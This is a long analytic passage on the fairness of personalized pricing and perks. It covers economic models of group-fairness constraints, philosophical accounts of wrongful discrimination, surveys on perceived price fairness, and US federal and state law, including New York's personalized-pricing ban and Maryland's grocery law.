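If one person values the good at $60 and the other at $100, selling to both at $60 brings in $120, more than the $100 from selling only to the second. Both buy, and the person who would have paid $100 keeps $40. If the values are $40 and $100, selling to both brings in only $80, so the seller charges $100 and the first person doesn't buy.

The choice of pairs matters just as much. Suppose three members of A value the good at $100, $70 and $50, and three members of B value it at $60, $50 and $30. The most profitable matching is this one:

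| Member of A | Member of B | Price | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $30 | $100 | Only the member of A buys |
| $70 | $60 | $60 | Both buy, and the member of A keeps $10 |
| $50 | $50 | $50 | Both buy |

The seller earns $320 out of a possible $360. Both groups face prices of $100, $60 and $50, which satisfies the rule exactly. The only person who gains from the rule belongs to the group with higher values, and the only person who can no longer buy belongs to the other group. To make the groups' prices match, the seller offers the highest price to the customer with the lowest value, because losing that sale reduces its revenue the least.

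Strack and Yang prove that this pattern is general. People with high values still pay their full value, people with low values don't buy, and only those in the middle keep some surplus. Average surplus can rise for both groups, but the protected group may gain more or less than the other, whether its values are low because its members are poorer or high because they have few alternatives.

Group size also matters, because the seller weights each person in a pair by their group's share of customers. Suppose 90 percent of customers belong to A. If a member of A values the good at $60 and a member of B at $100, the seller charges $60. If the values are reversed, it charges $100, since 0.9 × $100 is more than $60. Either way, the price equals what the good is worth to the member of A. As a group's share of the market grows, its average surplus therefore falls, and the smaller group benefits from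 prices based on the larger group's valuations.

Strack and Yang prove that a seller who must price groups alike always keeps more than half of the possible gains. In an example with no costs, the seller keeps at least 95 percent, compared with less than 40 percent if it charged everyone a single price.

A tougher rule could require equal outcomes, so that the two groups buy equally often and pay the same prices when they do. The seller would then match people by rank and charge each pair its lower value. In the example, the pairs would be $100 with $60, $70 with $50, and $50 with $30, at prices of $60, $50 and $30. Everybody buys, but members of A now keep $80 between them and members of B keep nothing. In larger populations, some members of the lower-value group keep a little under the original rule, but they would keep nothing under the tougher one. Requiring only equal average surplus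 would not help buyers, because a seller could comply by charging everyone their full value, which leaves both groups with zero surplus.

### Costs, guesses and competitors

Strack and Yang allow prices to differ with the cost of serving a customer. Such differences can benefit customers overall even if they open a gap between groups. Suppose two groups have values spread evenly from $0 to $100 but cost $10 and $30 per customer to serve. A single price would be $60 and leave each group with an average surplus of $8. Separate prices of $55 and $65 give the groups $10.13 and $6.13, slightly more in total, and the seller also earns more. Chen and Schwartz, in *Beyond price discrimination*, find that price differences based only on cost raise total consumer surplus for a broad class of demand, although the group that costs more to serve still loses.

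At ZipRecruiter, personal prices based on all the available data earned only about 30 percent of what perfect knowledge would have earned. Strack and Yang show that pairing also works with rough estimates, but the seller excludes fewer people. In their example, a customer whose estimated value is $40 might value the good at anything from $0 to $80. The seller then prices for only one person in a pair when one estimate is more than three times the other, instead of twice, as with exact values. The pair at $40 and $100 would face a price of about $57, and either might buy.

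Demand estimates can also be less accurate for one group than for another, and it is hard to predict whom the errors will harm. In the opening example, the right price for B is $50, at which 37.5 percent buy. Suppose the seller believes that 40 percent would buy at $50 and that each extra dollar loses it 2 percent of the group, when the true figure is 1.25 percent. It will charge $45, undercharging B even though it overestimated B's demand. Kallus and Zhou point out more generally that errors in predicted sales do not show who pays too much, because the price also depends on errors in the predicted reaction to price. *Learning Fair Demand Models* (2026) therefore treats estimating demand and setting prices as separate stages, with fairness conditions for the errors as well as for prices and sales. It also compares rules that make the groups equal with rules that aim to help the worse-off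 group. The difference matters because a seller can make the groups equal by making one worse off and the other no better.

Most of these models also assume that customers judge a price only by whether it is below what the product is worth to them. In *Personalized Pricing in Social Networks with Individual and Group Fairness Considerations*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2025) let customers compare prices with their friends and buy less if they find they are paying more. This gives the seller a commercial reason to narrow price gaps, but only between friends. The model also caps the difference between two groups' average prices.

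The assumption of a single seller is harder to relax. Cohen and colleagues leave competition for later work, and Chen, Qian and colleagues found only a few recent studies of fairness rules with two sellers. Without such rules, competition can make customers better off with personal prices, contrary to the usual worry, as in a 1988 model by Jacques-François Thisse and Xavier Vives that Strack and Yang cite. Suppose two shops at opposite ends of a ten-block street sell a product that costs them $20, and customers would pay $1 to avoid walking a block. If each shop has to set one price, both charge $30, because a shop that cut its price to win over distant customers would also have to give the discount to nearby ones. With personal prices, each shop can offer distant customers as little as $20, so the other has to respond customer by customer. A customer next door to a shop still pays $30, one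 halfway along the street pays $20, and the average is $25.

Only customers who can get to both shops receive that benefit. Suppose members of A have cars and can buy the product elsewhere for $25, while members of B have no cars and can reach only the local shop. Both groups value the product as in the opening example. Without a rule, the local shop charges A just under $25 and B $50. If it has to charge everyone the same, it can earn about $7.20 in total from one average customer in each group by charging just under $25. It can earn $11.25 by charging $50 and losing A to its rival, so it keeps the price at $50. Each shop then charges both groups the same price, but B still pays twice as much as A.

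## Does fairness bind companies as it binds governments?

In the last example, people without cars paid $50 at the only shop they could reach, while people with cars bought the same product elsewhere for $25. If a city ran the shop, residents could demand a reason for the price. Philosophers disagree about whether a private shop owes its customers a reason, and the same disagreement applies to upgrades, coupons and early access.

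### What a government owes that a shop may not

People must pay taxes, and they cannot get a passport from anyone but their government. A government acts in their name and with their money, so it owes each of them equal concern and has to give reasons they can contest. A city that collected rubbish weekly in one district and monthly in another could not defend this by saying the first district was more profitable.

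A shop owns what it sells, so it may close on Mondays or stop stocking shampoo without asking anyone, and a customer who dislikes its terms can buy elsewhere. On this view, the freedom to leave protects customers roughly as a right to be given reasons protects citizens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* describes a related argument, that principles of justice may govern only a society's major political and economic institutions. Reducing inequality would then be the state's job, and individuals could run their affairs as they liked.

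Lippert-Rasmussen (2006), in *Private Discrimination*, finds no intrinsic moral difference between discrimination by the state and by private parties, since in his view the consequences matter whoever causes them. He argues that a single refusal by a landlord or an employer may have negligible consequences, but many together can do as much damage as a discriminatory law. He can still accept that a government usually does more harm when it discriminates, because its decisions apply to everybody at once.

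The argument from ownership looks strongest for perks. An airline doesn't have to give anyone a free upgrade, so it may seem entitled to choose who gets one. Lippert-Rasmussen discusses a similar case, a philanthropist who favors one group but leaves nobody worse off than if he had kept his money. He concedes that a libertarian can hardly say such a person violates anyone's rights. But he notes, as a possible reply, that many people think parents who do more for their children than they have to must still treat them equally.

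An airline is only loosely comparable to a family, since parents have special duties to their children before they buy any presents. But members of a loyalty program gave the airline their business partly for the chance of an upgrade, so they have some claim to a ranking that isn't rigged against them.

### When customers cannot leave

The freedom to leave protects customers only if they have an alternative. The residents of the two Washington postcodes where Amazon stopped sending its vans had few shops nearby, and the blind woman near Las Vegas who depends on ride-hailing apps for doctors' appointments can choose between two companies at most. For people in their position, a private company's decision has much the same effect as a government's.

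What customers would have to give up also matters. A passenger can still arrive without a first-class seat, but nobody can do without food or medicine. The same company may therefore owe its customers more in some decisions than in others. An airline that runs the only flights out of a small city has a stronger duty to be fair about fares, or about whom it rebooks first after a cancellation, than about who gets an upgrade.

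Competition may not protect customers if sellers use the same software. Suppose four grocery chains each use their own software to choose who gets discounts, and each wrongly rejects 10 percent of the shoppers who would have responded. If the errors are independent, one such shopper in 10,000 is rejected by all four chains. If the chains all buy the same scores from one vendor, one in 10 is rejected by all four and cannot get a discount by switching stores. The six suppliers in the FTC staff's study had at least 250 clients between them, so shared software is common. But clients can use different data and settings, so it is unknown how often shared software leads to the same decision about the same person.

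Some companies control access to work, travel or communication. A driver loses income when a ride-hailing app drops them to the bottom of its queue, and a person who loses a phone or payment account may be unable to apply for jobs. These decisions resemble a government's refusal of a license. Long before software, English courts imposed special duties on such businesses, requiring innkeepers and common carriers to accept any traveler who could pay, if they had room.

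A dominant company's duties of fairness come from other people's dependence on it, however that dependence arose. They are therefore not a punishment for success, even though a company can acquire them by attracting most of the customers. They can also be lighter than a government's. A dominant grocer need not meet a welfare office's standards when it sets prices, but it can reasonably be expected to explain its rules, correct wrong data and avoid shutting out a whole district.

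### Three accounts of wrongful discrimination

Philosophers who agree that companies can discriminate wrongly still disagree about what makes it wrong. Two rules illustrate the disagreement. Under the upgrade rule, the airline on the imagined flight ranks passengers by loyalty status, and 20 percent of the men but 10 percent of the women get upgrades. Under the coupon rule, a grocer sends a weekly $5 coupon to shoppers who would be persuaded by it to buy, so people with no other store nearby never get one. Suppose most of those people belong to an ethnic minority concentrated in one district. Neither rule uses a protected characteristic.

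The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman argued in *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008) that it is wrong to draw distinctions that demean people, that is, treat them as having lower moral worth. Whether a distinction demeans depends on what it expresses in its social setting, including the history of the group affected and the power of the person who draws it. Neither the intention behind the distinction nor the victim's feelings determines whether it demeans.

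By this standard the upgrade rule is probably acceptable. Ranking passengers by status expresses that the airline values spending, and most passengers of both sexes stay in their seats. The rule would be harder to accept if gate agents could skip people who did not look as if they belonged in first class. The coupon rule also seems harmless, because nothing about it singles out the minority as inferior. The case against it is stronger if the grocer excludes a district where banks once refused to lend because of who lived there. Excluding the same streets again could express that their residents are inferior, which a ranking by purchases does not.

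Benjamin Eidelson argues that discrimination is wrong because of how people reach a decision. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his view, respecting others as equals means trying to find out what their interests are and giving those interests equal weight unless there is good reason to discount them. Software does not deliberate in this sense, so the account has to apply to the people who choose what it should maximize.

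Managers who rank everyone by status do not give women's interests less weight. But suppose an analyst tells them that ranking by corporate contract reduces the number of seats women get and earns the airline nothing. They keep it, though they would have removed it if it had reduced the number of seats men get. On Eidelson's account, keeping the list becomes disrespectful even though the list has not changed. The grocer's managers consider all their customers' interests only as far as they affect profit. That may be cold, but on this account it is wrongful discrimination only if they would have cared more about a district with different residents.

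Lippert-Rasmussen defines discrimination as treating people worse because they belong to a socially salient group, meaning one that affects how people deal with one another in many areas of life. Sex and race define such groups, but eye color does not. Shoppers whom a grocer labels "non-loyal" are not such a group either, so a bad offer based on that label alone can be unjust without being discrimination.

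His definition can include indirect discrimination. One of his examples is an employer who hires for physical strength because the machines require it, but only because a male-dominated society designed them for men. The employer may be involved in indirect discrimination without being to blame. The same could be true of an airline that rewards business travel if women fly less for work because employers prefer to send men.

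In his view, discrimination is bad because of the harm it does, and harm counts for more when it falls on people who are already badly off. What people deserve also matters. Lippert-Rasmussen (2020) has since stressed that welfare, priority for the worse off, and desert cannot be reduced to one another.

By this standard, the upgrade rule does little wrong. The women who miss out spend a few hours in a narrower seat, and few of them are among the worst off. A frequent flyer might also claim to deserve the upgrade, though less convincingly if an employer paid for the flights. The coupon rule is more serious because five dollars a week comes to $260 a year, more than a week's income for a household that lives on $250 a week.

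The accounts differ most when motive and harm don't coincide. A programmer who dislikes a religion might secretly rank its members last among passengers who tie on everything else, though no such tie ever decides a seat. On Eidelson's account this is wrong, because the programmer gives some people's interests less weight. Hellman's verdict would depend on whether a line of code that nobody reads can express anything. Lippert-Rasmussen can say that the programmer has a bad character, but cannot point to any harm. The philosopher Richard Arneson has suggested that those who care about harm could avoid this problem by judging rules instead of single acts. Discrimination usually does damage, so a rule against it may prevent the most harm if people follow it even in harmless cases.

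Accounts based on disrespect conflict with the view, held by T. M. Scanlon and others, that whether an act is permissible depends on what a person does, and that a bad motive reflects only on the person. Someone who rescues a drowning child in order to appear on television has still done something permissible.

The relevant evidence depends on which account one accepts. To show harm, one needs to know who received what and how much it mattered to them, while showing disrespect requires knowing what the managers knew and why they kept the rule, which may mean obtaining internal emails. An outsider who measures a gap between groups has evidence of harm but very little evidence of disrespect.

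### Is it unfair to charge people different prices?

After Amazon's DVD prices caused an outcry in 2000, the economist Paul Krugman called such pricing undeniably unfair because "some people pay more just because of who they are". *Much Ado About Price Discrimination* (Marcoux 2006) argues that the same complaint applies to uniform prices. If a seller charges everyone $20, a buyer who would have paid $50 gains $30, while a buyer who would have paid $25 gains only $5, just because of who they are. If the seller instead charges each buyer the most that buyer would pay, both gain close to nothing, so their gains are about equal.

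Fairness might mean applying the same rule to everyone, however much each person gains. Marcoux replies that "charge each buyer the most he would pay" is also a single rule, so this kind of fairness gives no reason to prefer uniform prices either.

Neither argument gives customers much reason to welcome personal prices. The buyers' gains become equal because the seller takes $30 from one and $5 from the other, which leaves both worse off. A seller could also apply the rule "charge women double" consistently, so a fair procedure must require more than consistency. However, Marcoux needs to show only that fairness doesn't demand a single price, not that personal prices are better, and his case for that narrower claim is fairly strong.

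Elegido (2011), in *The Ethics of Price Discrimination*, defends the practice on different grounds. Some products could not exist if everyone paid the same price, and in many such cases the seller earns no more than an average return. Even where that isn't so, he argues, giving one customer a better deal does not wrong the others.

*Progressive Pricing* (Coker and Izaret, 2020) gives an example of a product that is profitable only if buyers pay different prices. A program costs $100,000 to develop and $1 per copy to supply. It would sell 2,500 copies at $30, 5,000 at $10 or 10,000 at $5. The best single price, $30, brings in $72,500 after the cost of the copies, so the company would not develop the program. If it can charge each buyer the highest of the three prices they would pay, it brings in $115,000 after the cost of the copies and makes a profit of $15,000. Even the people who pay $30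 are better off than if the program did not exist.

Elegido rejects Marcoux's focus on the most a buyer would pay, because it would imply that a seller who fails to charge a desperate customer more is being unfair to everyone else, which he considers perverse. He judges prices by the open market instead. In his example, a tired traveler pays $300 for a hotel room and learns at breakfast that another guest paid $80. The $300 price is fair if a substantial portion of the guests pay it, but a $500 price charged to only one guest would be suspect. This test permits group discounts and early-booking rates, but it would rule out many fully personal prices, because hardly anyone else pays them.

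Every sale creates a gain for the buyer and seller to divide, which is the difference between what the product is worth to the buyer and what it costs the seller. Moriarty (2021), in *Why Online Personalized Pricing is Unfair*, argues that an online retailer that personalizes prices competes unfairly for this gain, and should either disclose the practice or stop. Suppose a shampoo costs a shop $4 to supply and is worth $10 to Ana. She and the shop are dividing $6, but the shop has used her data to estimate the most she will pay, while she knows nothing about its costs.

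In *Big Data and Personalized Pricing*, Steinberg (2019) doubts that disclosure would be enough. He imagines a shopper called Bill, who receives a message saying that his limit for some DVDs is $40 and that Alex will pay only $16. The message is honest, but it tells Bill and Alex that they do not have equal standing as customers. A senior discount is different, because everyone can see who qualifies and why. Steinberg's main argument is that people benefit from markets because they can shop around and keep some of the gain, and that shopping around is pointless if every seller knows every buyer's limit.

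Marcoux expects competition to prevent this. If Amazon charged each customer the most they would pay, Barnes & Noble could use the same technology to undercut it by a fixed percentage. Amazon would respond, and prices would fall toward cost. Steinberg answers that personal prices are possible only where sellers have market power, and that such sellers have little reason to undercut one another. He seems too pessimistic about markets with two real rivals. If both know that Bill would pay $40, each earns more by selling to him at $39 than by losing him. But Marcoux's argument does not apply to the woman without a car, who has only one shop within reach. He would leave lasting market power to antitrust law, but the lack of a second shop in her district does not violate that law.

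### Should prices rise with ability to pay?

Coker and Izaret go further than Marcoux or Elegido. They work for Boston Consulting Group, which advises companies on pricing, and they argue that personal prices can be better than uniform ones if sellers charge only a share, such as half, of the most each customer would pay. They compare Alice, a businesswoman who earns $25,000 a month, with Bob, a student who lives on $2,500. They measure the benefit of income by its natural logarithm, so a dollar matters less to Alice. Both subscribe to a journal, which is worth 0.1 units of well-being to her and 0.05 to him.

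| Prices for Alice and Bob | Alice's net benefit | Bob's net benefit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 and $20 | 0.0992 | 0.0420 | 0.1412 |
| $35 and $5 | 0.0986 | 0.0480 | 0.1466 |

The journal earns $40 either way. With unequal prices, total welfare is higher, the gap is smaller, and Bob, the worse off of the two, does better. Coker and Izaret conclude that people who care about total welfare, equality or priority for the worst off should all prefer unequal prices.

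The result depends on holding the journal's income at $40. With these figures, Alice would pay up to about $2,380 a month and Bob up to about $122. A seller that asked for half of each amount would charge Alice about $1,190 and Bob $61, which is three times the uniform price. Bob's net benefit would fall to about 0.025. The rule helps poorer customers only if the seller gives up the extra revenue, which a company that has just learned what its customers would pay has little reason to do. *Does Price Personalization Ethically Outperform Unitary Pricing?* (Mazrekaj, Verhagen and colleagues, 2024) extends the model in a simulation and finds that the original conclusion depends crucially on the numbers chosen. The simulation also includes the distress of customers who think personal prices are unfair.

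Coker and Izaret accept that some reasons for a high willingness to pay do not justify a high price. They cite John Locke's example of a ship that has lost its anchors and meets another with one to spare. Locke thought the second captain should charge the same price he would charge a ship that was not in distress. Charging Alice more because she is rich passes this test, whereas charging the woman without a car more because she can't reach another shop looks much more like selling the anchor at a premium. But both customers may look the same in a seller's data, since both keep buying when the price goes up.

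### What people judge fair

In 1986 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economists Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler published *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking*, based on telephone surveys in Toronto and Vancouver. In one question, a hardware store raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a snowstorm, and 82 percent of 107 people called this unfair. In another, a grocery chain charges 5 percent more in a town where it has no competitors, although its costs there are the same, and 76 percent of 101 people called that unfair. In a third, a landlord raises the rent $40 a month more than planned after learning that the tenant has taken a job nearby and is unlikely to move, and 91 percent of 157 people called that unfair. The last two cases are simple versions of what pricing software does when it charges more to customers who are unlikely to leave.

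How a seller presents a price also matters. When a car was in short supply, 71 percent of respondents thought it unfair for a dealer to start charging $200 above the list price, but only 42 percent thought it unfair for the dealer to stop giving a $200 discount.

Later surveys covered personal prices directly. In a 2005 US survey that Coker and Izaret cite, 87 percent disagreed that it was acceptable for an online store to charge people different prices for the same product during the same hour. Seventy-two percent also rejected the idea that a store where they often shopped could charge them less than others because it was more eager to keep them as customers.

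Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius ran two representative surveys of Dutch adults in 2016. In the first, with 1,233 people, more than 80 percent considered online price discrimination unfair to some degree, and 72 percent leaned toward a ban. When the question described it as a discount, about 65 percent still found it unacceptable. It made little difference whether the respondents or other people would benefit. Almost 80 percent thought that shops should have to inform customers.

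The second survey asked 1,202 people about 15 examples. They found only three clearly acceptable: student discounts, cheaper soft drinks for people who buy several bottles, and supermarket discounts for customers with a loyalty card. The loyalty card discount, the most accepted of all, can conceal highly personal offers. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius suggest that shoppers may assume every cardholder gets the same deal. That would also help explain the contrast with the American survey, which made clear that the store was favoring some customers.

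In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey of 4,594 US adults, 68 percent found it unacceptable for companies to offer deals or discounts based on an automated "personal finance score" built from many kinds of consumer data.

Attitudes may have changed since these surveys, as shoppers have become used to apps with changing prices. In Marketplace's *Why bans on surveillance pricing are gaining traction* (2026), the retail analyst Neil Saunders says that consumers accept shifting fares for flights and rides because seats and cars are limited, but are much less likely to tolerate shifting prices in shops, where goods are plentiful. The Dutch respondents, however, disapproved even of airlines that raise fares when a plane is nearly full. Airlines have done this for decades, so people may put up with a practice for years without thinking it fair.

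Majorities can be wrong about ethics, and Coker and Izaret think these majorities are. But respondents agree fairly consistently that a seller should not charge people more because they have little choice but to buy. Elegido, Steinberg, and Coker and Izaret all share this concern in some form, although they disagree about uniform prices. None of the survey questions asked about price gaps between protected groups, so we can't tell from the answers how people would judge a pricing rule that no individual objects to but that leaves one group paying more.

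### Do small stakes excuse unequal treatment?

Most of these decisions are minor, such as who gets a coupon or a middle seat. Checking every one for fairness would cost more than some of them are worth. A mistake that costs a customer $2 once seems to need an apology at most.

Lippert-Rasmussen gives a reason to tolerate some arbitrary treatment. An employer with an odd dislike of green eyes rarely does serious harm, because other employers do not share the dislike. Green-eyed applicants can find work elsewhere and will conclude that the employer is strange. Sellers that buy similar software and train it on similar data, however, may all disadvantage the same customers.

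Suppose a household spends $1,000 a year with each of 20 sellers, and each seller charges half of its customers 3 percent more, or $30. If the sellers choose those customers independently, an average household pays $300 extra a year, and about 19 households in 20 pay between $180 and $420. If all the sellers use the same score, half the households pay $600 extra and the other half pay nothing extra. After ten years, a household in the first half has paid $6,000 more than one in the second. Each seller's records look the same in both cases, with half the customers paying $30 more, an overcharge too small to be worth a complaint.

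Zuiderveen Borgesius warned in 2018 that many small pricing decisions could together lead to certain groups consistently paying more. In the example, this could happen if the shared score tracks a protected characteristic. The losses also do more damage to people who have little, and they can feed back into the data, as they did for Dev, who never reached the airline's spending threshold.

This argument makes it hard to assign responsibility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, accounts based on accumulated harm do not easily explain why any one person is at fault when that person's contribution is tiny and the pattern would exist without it. Each of the 20 sellers could say that it took $30 and that others are responsible for the remaining $570.

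This defense works better for individuals than for companies. A prejudiced landlord with one flat makes a few decisions a year, whereas a retailer applies one rule to millions of people. If it charges half of a million customers $30 more, that one decision costs them $15 million in total. A vendor that supplies the score to all 20 sellers has contributed to the whole $600. Each seller can also see in its own records how it treats the same person over time. The shopper who gets no coupon this week because she has no other store nearby will get none in the next 51 weeks for the same reason.

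Small stakes are a better excuse for unequal treatment when different people lose out over time. This happens in a price test that keeps reassigning customers to price groups at random, or in a lottery for test places if the company holds one often enough. A rule that always disadvantages the same people needs a better justification, even if each loss is equally small.

Those who think justice is the state's responsibility could argue that companies should be free to price as they like, and that the government should compensate anyone who loses out through taxes and benefits. Companies would then not have to judge who is badly off, which they are poorly placed to do. But a government can compensate only for losses it can identify, and the records of who received which offer belong to the companies.

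## Which laws apply?

Two kinds of law limit how private companies decide who pays what and who gets perks. Discrimination law forbids disparate treatment by race and some other characteristics, and in some places and industries it also forbids disparate impact. Personal-data pricing laws, most passed since 2025, restrict how a seller may use information about a person to set that person's price, regardless of what group the person belongs to.

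### One coat, four ways to charge more

Suppose a chain sells the same coat online and in its stores for $100, and is deciding which customers should pay $110.

| Who pays $110 | Discrimination law | Personal-data pricing law |
|---|---|---|
| Women, identified from their accounts | Forbids it where the law covers sex discrimination in sales | Forbids it |
| Anyone who has looked at the coat online three times | Allows it, unless these customers come mostly from one protected group and the law covers disparate impact | Forbids it |
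| Everyone in a mostly minority district that has no rival store | Forbids it only if the law covers disparate impact and the chain cannot justify the price | Allows it |
| Half of all visitors, chosen at random | Allows it | Probably allows it |

The chain can charge more in a whole district without information about any individual, so a ban on using personal data does not prevent this. Princeton Review's tutoring prices worked roughly this way. The random test is only "probably" legal because a shop usually has to remember which price it showed each visitor, and a court might count that as using personal data.

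Many discrimination statutes also guarantee equal access to a business's "privileges" or "advantages", which can include a better seat or an invitation, whereas the pricing laws mostly cover prices and discounts.

### Federal discrimination law

Title II of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 entitles everyone to equal enjoyment of public accommodations regardless of race, color, religion or national origin. A hotel that gave free room upgrades only to white guests would violate it. But Title II does not prohibit discrimination by sex, age or disability. It applies to hotels, restaurants, gas stations and places of entertainment, but not to most shops, and courts have been reluctant to apply it to websites. A customer who wins gets a court order and legal fees but no damages, so few people would sue over a small discount.

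Section 1981, which dates from the Civil Rights Act of 1866, gives everyone the same right to make contracts that white citizens have, and since 1991 it has expressly covered the benefits and terms of a contract. It applies to ordinary shopping, since a purchase is a contract whether in a store or online, and it lets victims recover damages. However, the statute covers only race, including ancestry and ethnic background, and the Supreme Court held in 1982 that it requires intentional discrimination. In *Comcast v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020), the court added that plaintiffs must show they would not have suffered the loss if their race had been different. A claim over a coupon model that ranks people by past purchases will almost never meet these requirements, however unequal the results. The statute also protects white customers, so a company that tried to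 close a racial gap by sending larger coupons to Black customers would risk a lawsuit.

No general federal law prohibits shops from charging women or older people more for ordinary goods, but some industries have their own rules. Airlines may not discriminate by race, color, national origin, religion, sex or ancestry, and a separate statute covers disability. A gate agent who skipped women on the upgrade list would break the sex discrimination rule, but the list itself probably complies because it ranks men and women by the same eight factors.

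The Americans with Disabilities Act goes further than the other federal statutes that apply to shopping. It bars shops and hotels from using eligibility criteria that tend to screen out disabled people, unless the criteria are necessary. It can also require a business to change its practices. A blind shopper who can't use a store's coupon app therefore has a legal argument even if nobody meant to exclude her. Courts disagree about whether the act covers businesses that exist only online.

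Credit law matters for perks because airlines and stores link many of them to credit cards. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate by race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, or because an applicant's income comes from public assistance. It covers a bank's decisions about who gets a Delta card and at what interest rate, but it does not clearly cover Delta's decision to move cardholders up the upgrade list, because that decision does not grant credit.

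### Disparate impact since April 2025

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The order directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing it and to review their pending cases, including those about credit. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed a rule under which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act would no longer support disparate-impact claims. A month later the Justice Department repealed its own regulations against disparate impact in programs that receive federal money.

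An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so private plaintiffs can still bring the disparate-impact claims that the Supreme Court recognized under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. Federal law offered little protection for coupons and upgrades before the order, so the order changed less there than in housing or credit. Section 1981 already required proof of intent, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether Title II covers disparate impact. The women on the imagined flight would have had a weak federal claim even before the order.

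Some states are moving in the opposite direction from the federal government. In December 2025 New Jersey's civil rights agency adopted detailed rules on disparate impact under state law that cover public accommodations as well as jobs, housing and credit. A New Jersey shop whose discount software burdened one ethnic group could therefore have to justify it, even though the federal government would not pursue the case.

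### California and the Tinder case

California's Unruh Civil Rights Act covers business establishments "of every kind whatsoever" and lists many more characteristics than federal law does, including sex, disability, marital status, primary language and immigration status. Courts have also applied it to arbitrary discrimination on other grounds. A victim can recover at least $4,000 per violation, which makes a lawsuit over a small price difference worthwhile. In 1985 the state's supreme court ruled against a car wash that gave women a discount on "Ladies' Day".

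The dating app Tinder used to charge users aged 30 and over $19.99 a month for its premium service and younger users $9.99 or $14.99. One user, Allan Candelore, sued. The trial judge dismissed the case, accepting that younger people tend to have less money. In *Candelore v. Tinder* (2018), a California appeals court reversed the dismissal. It reasoned that a business may not use age as a stand-in for income, even if market research shows that the two are correlated, because many individuals do not fit the pattern. The court allowed the case to continue without deciding whether Tinder was liable.

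In economic terms, Tinder was charging a lower price to the group that was more sensitive to price, as the textbook formula recommends. The court's answer was that a statistically accurate formula is no defense when the seller sorts people by a characteristic the act protects. (It treated discounts for children and seniors differently, because other state laws encourage them.)

A company that sorts customers directly by income or spending faces much less legal risk. In *Harris v. Capital Growth Investors* (1991), two women on public assistance challenged a landlord who accepted only tenants with an income of at least three times the rent. They argued that the rule hurt women more than men. The California Supreme Court held that the Unruh Act requires intentional discrimination, except where it overlaps with disability law, and that businesses may apply the same financial criteria to everyone.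 Ranking customers by spending has the same legal advantage, though it may produce a larger gap between groups than Tinder's prices did.

Two more California laws deal with sex and price. Since 1996, one has barred businesses from charging men and women different prices for similar services, such as haircuts or dry cleaning, unless the work takes more time, is more difficult or costs more. Since 2023, the other has barred sellers from charging different prices for substantially similar goods because they market one version to women and the other to men. The second law would apply to a pink razor that costs more than an otherwise identical blue one, but not to an app that charges individual customers different prices for the same razor. The Unruh Act covers that practice if the software uses sex as an input.

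### New York: from a label to a ban

Since November 10, 2025, businesses in New York that use personal data and an algorithm to set someone's price have had to display a notice beside it. According to Loeb & Loeb's *One Fair Price Act* (2026), the notice must read "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA." The state can seek up to $1,000 per violation. The National Retail Federation, a trade group, sued, arguing that the notice forced its members to speak against their will, and a federal judge dismissed the case in October 2025. The law exempts insurers, many financial companies, and discounts below the price in a customer's existing subscription, but it has no general exemption for coupons. Shoppers can't tell from the notice which data the company used or whether their price is higher or lower than other people's.

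In June 2026 the New York legislature passed the One Fair Price Act, which would replace the notice with a ban on personalized pricing. According to Wilson Sonsini's *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul has until December 31 to act on the bill. She had not signed it by mid-November. Smalley's *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (2026) reports that supporters worry she could weaken the bill while signing it, because New York governors can negotiate changes to a bill that has already passed.

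The final text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), defines surveillance pricing as a price that an algorithm sets at least partly from personal data, so that different customers get different prices for the same thing. Insurance, credit decisions and prices required by law are exempt. Personalized discounts remain legal if they fit one of several descriptions:

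- A loyalty program may offer discounts on public terms to everyone who joins. It may have tiers based on past purchases, provided the company doesn't combine those records with other personal data.
- A company may give a discount to a broad class of people who identify themselves, such as veterans, teachers or seniors, and may use a birthday or a membership anniversary.
- A seller may base a discount on what a customer has bought from it before, including how recently and how often, if it discloses this and uses no other data.
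- An online marketplace may use a customer's purchases from one independent seller for discounts on that seller's goods, and may offer new customers of a seller a one-time discount.

In each case, everyone who meets the disclosed conditions must get the discount, and the discount must comply with discrimination law. The seller must also calculate the discount from a "reference price" that it has openly offered for a substantial recent period. If a shop listed a toothbrush at $10 but sold none at that price, it could not describe lower prices as discounts.

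These rules would change how sellers target coupons. The home-decor retailer whose model used 61 inputs, including clicks on emails and visits to the shopping cart, could not use it to set New Yorkers' discounts. It could instead offer 20 percent off to anyone who had not bought for 60 days, as long as it stated that condition. Regular customers could then wait 60 days to qualify, so the retailer would lose some of the profit from targeting. Kroger could not use guesses about income to decide who gets lower prices. A seller could still run random price tests, as Instacart says it did, if it did not use personal data to assign the prices.

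Only the attorney general could enforce the act. According to Wilson Sonsini, the legislature removed an earlier provision that would have let individuals sue. The maximum penalty would be $5,000 for a first violation and $20,000 for each later one. The act would take effect 180 days after becoming law, which would be mid-2027 if Hochul signs it at the end of December.

### Maryland's grocery law and its exemptions

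Ceryanek (2026) reported in *Two new Maryland laws take effect* that Maryland's law took effect on October 1, 2026. It applies to food stores of at least 15,000 square feet and to companies that deliver groceries. These businesses may not use personal data to charge a customer a higher price for food that is exempt from sales tax, which generally means groceries and not hot meals. The price ban does not cover shampoo, even if the customer buys it in the same store.

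The Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026) lists the exemptions, which include promotional offers, loyalty benefits, temporary discounts meant to keep existing customers, prices that come with a subscription, and any price offered to a consumer who agrees to provide personal data in exchange for it.

Critics such as Hepner and Nguyen, who regard a personalized discount as a personalized price, have good reason to object to this list. If a store uses purchase records to send Ana a $1 coupon and Ben a $2 coupon for the same $6 box of cereal, Ana pays a dollar more because of her data. The law appears to allow this, although it would forbid setting the price at $4 and charging Ana $5. It bans "higher" prices without defining a normal price to compare them with, whereas the New York bill includes a reference price. The consent exemption may be wider still,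 if a shopper can agree by accepting an app's terms.

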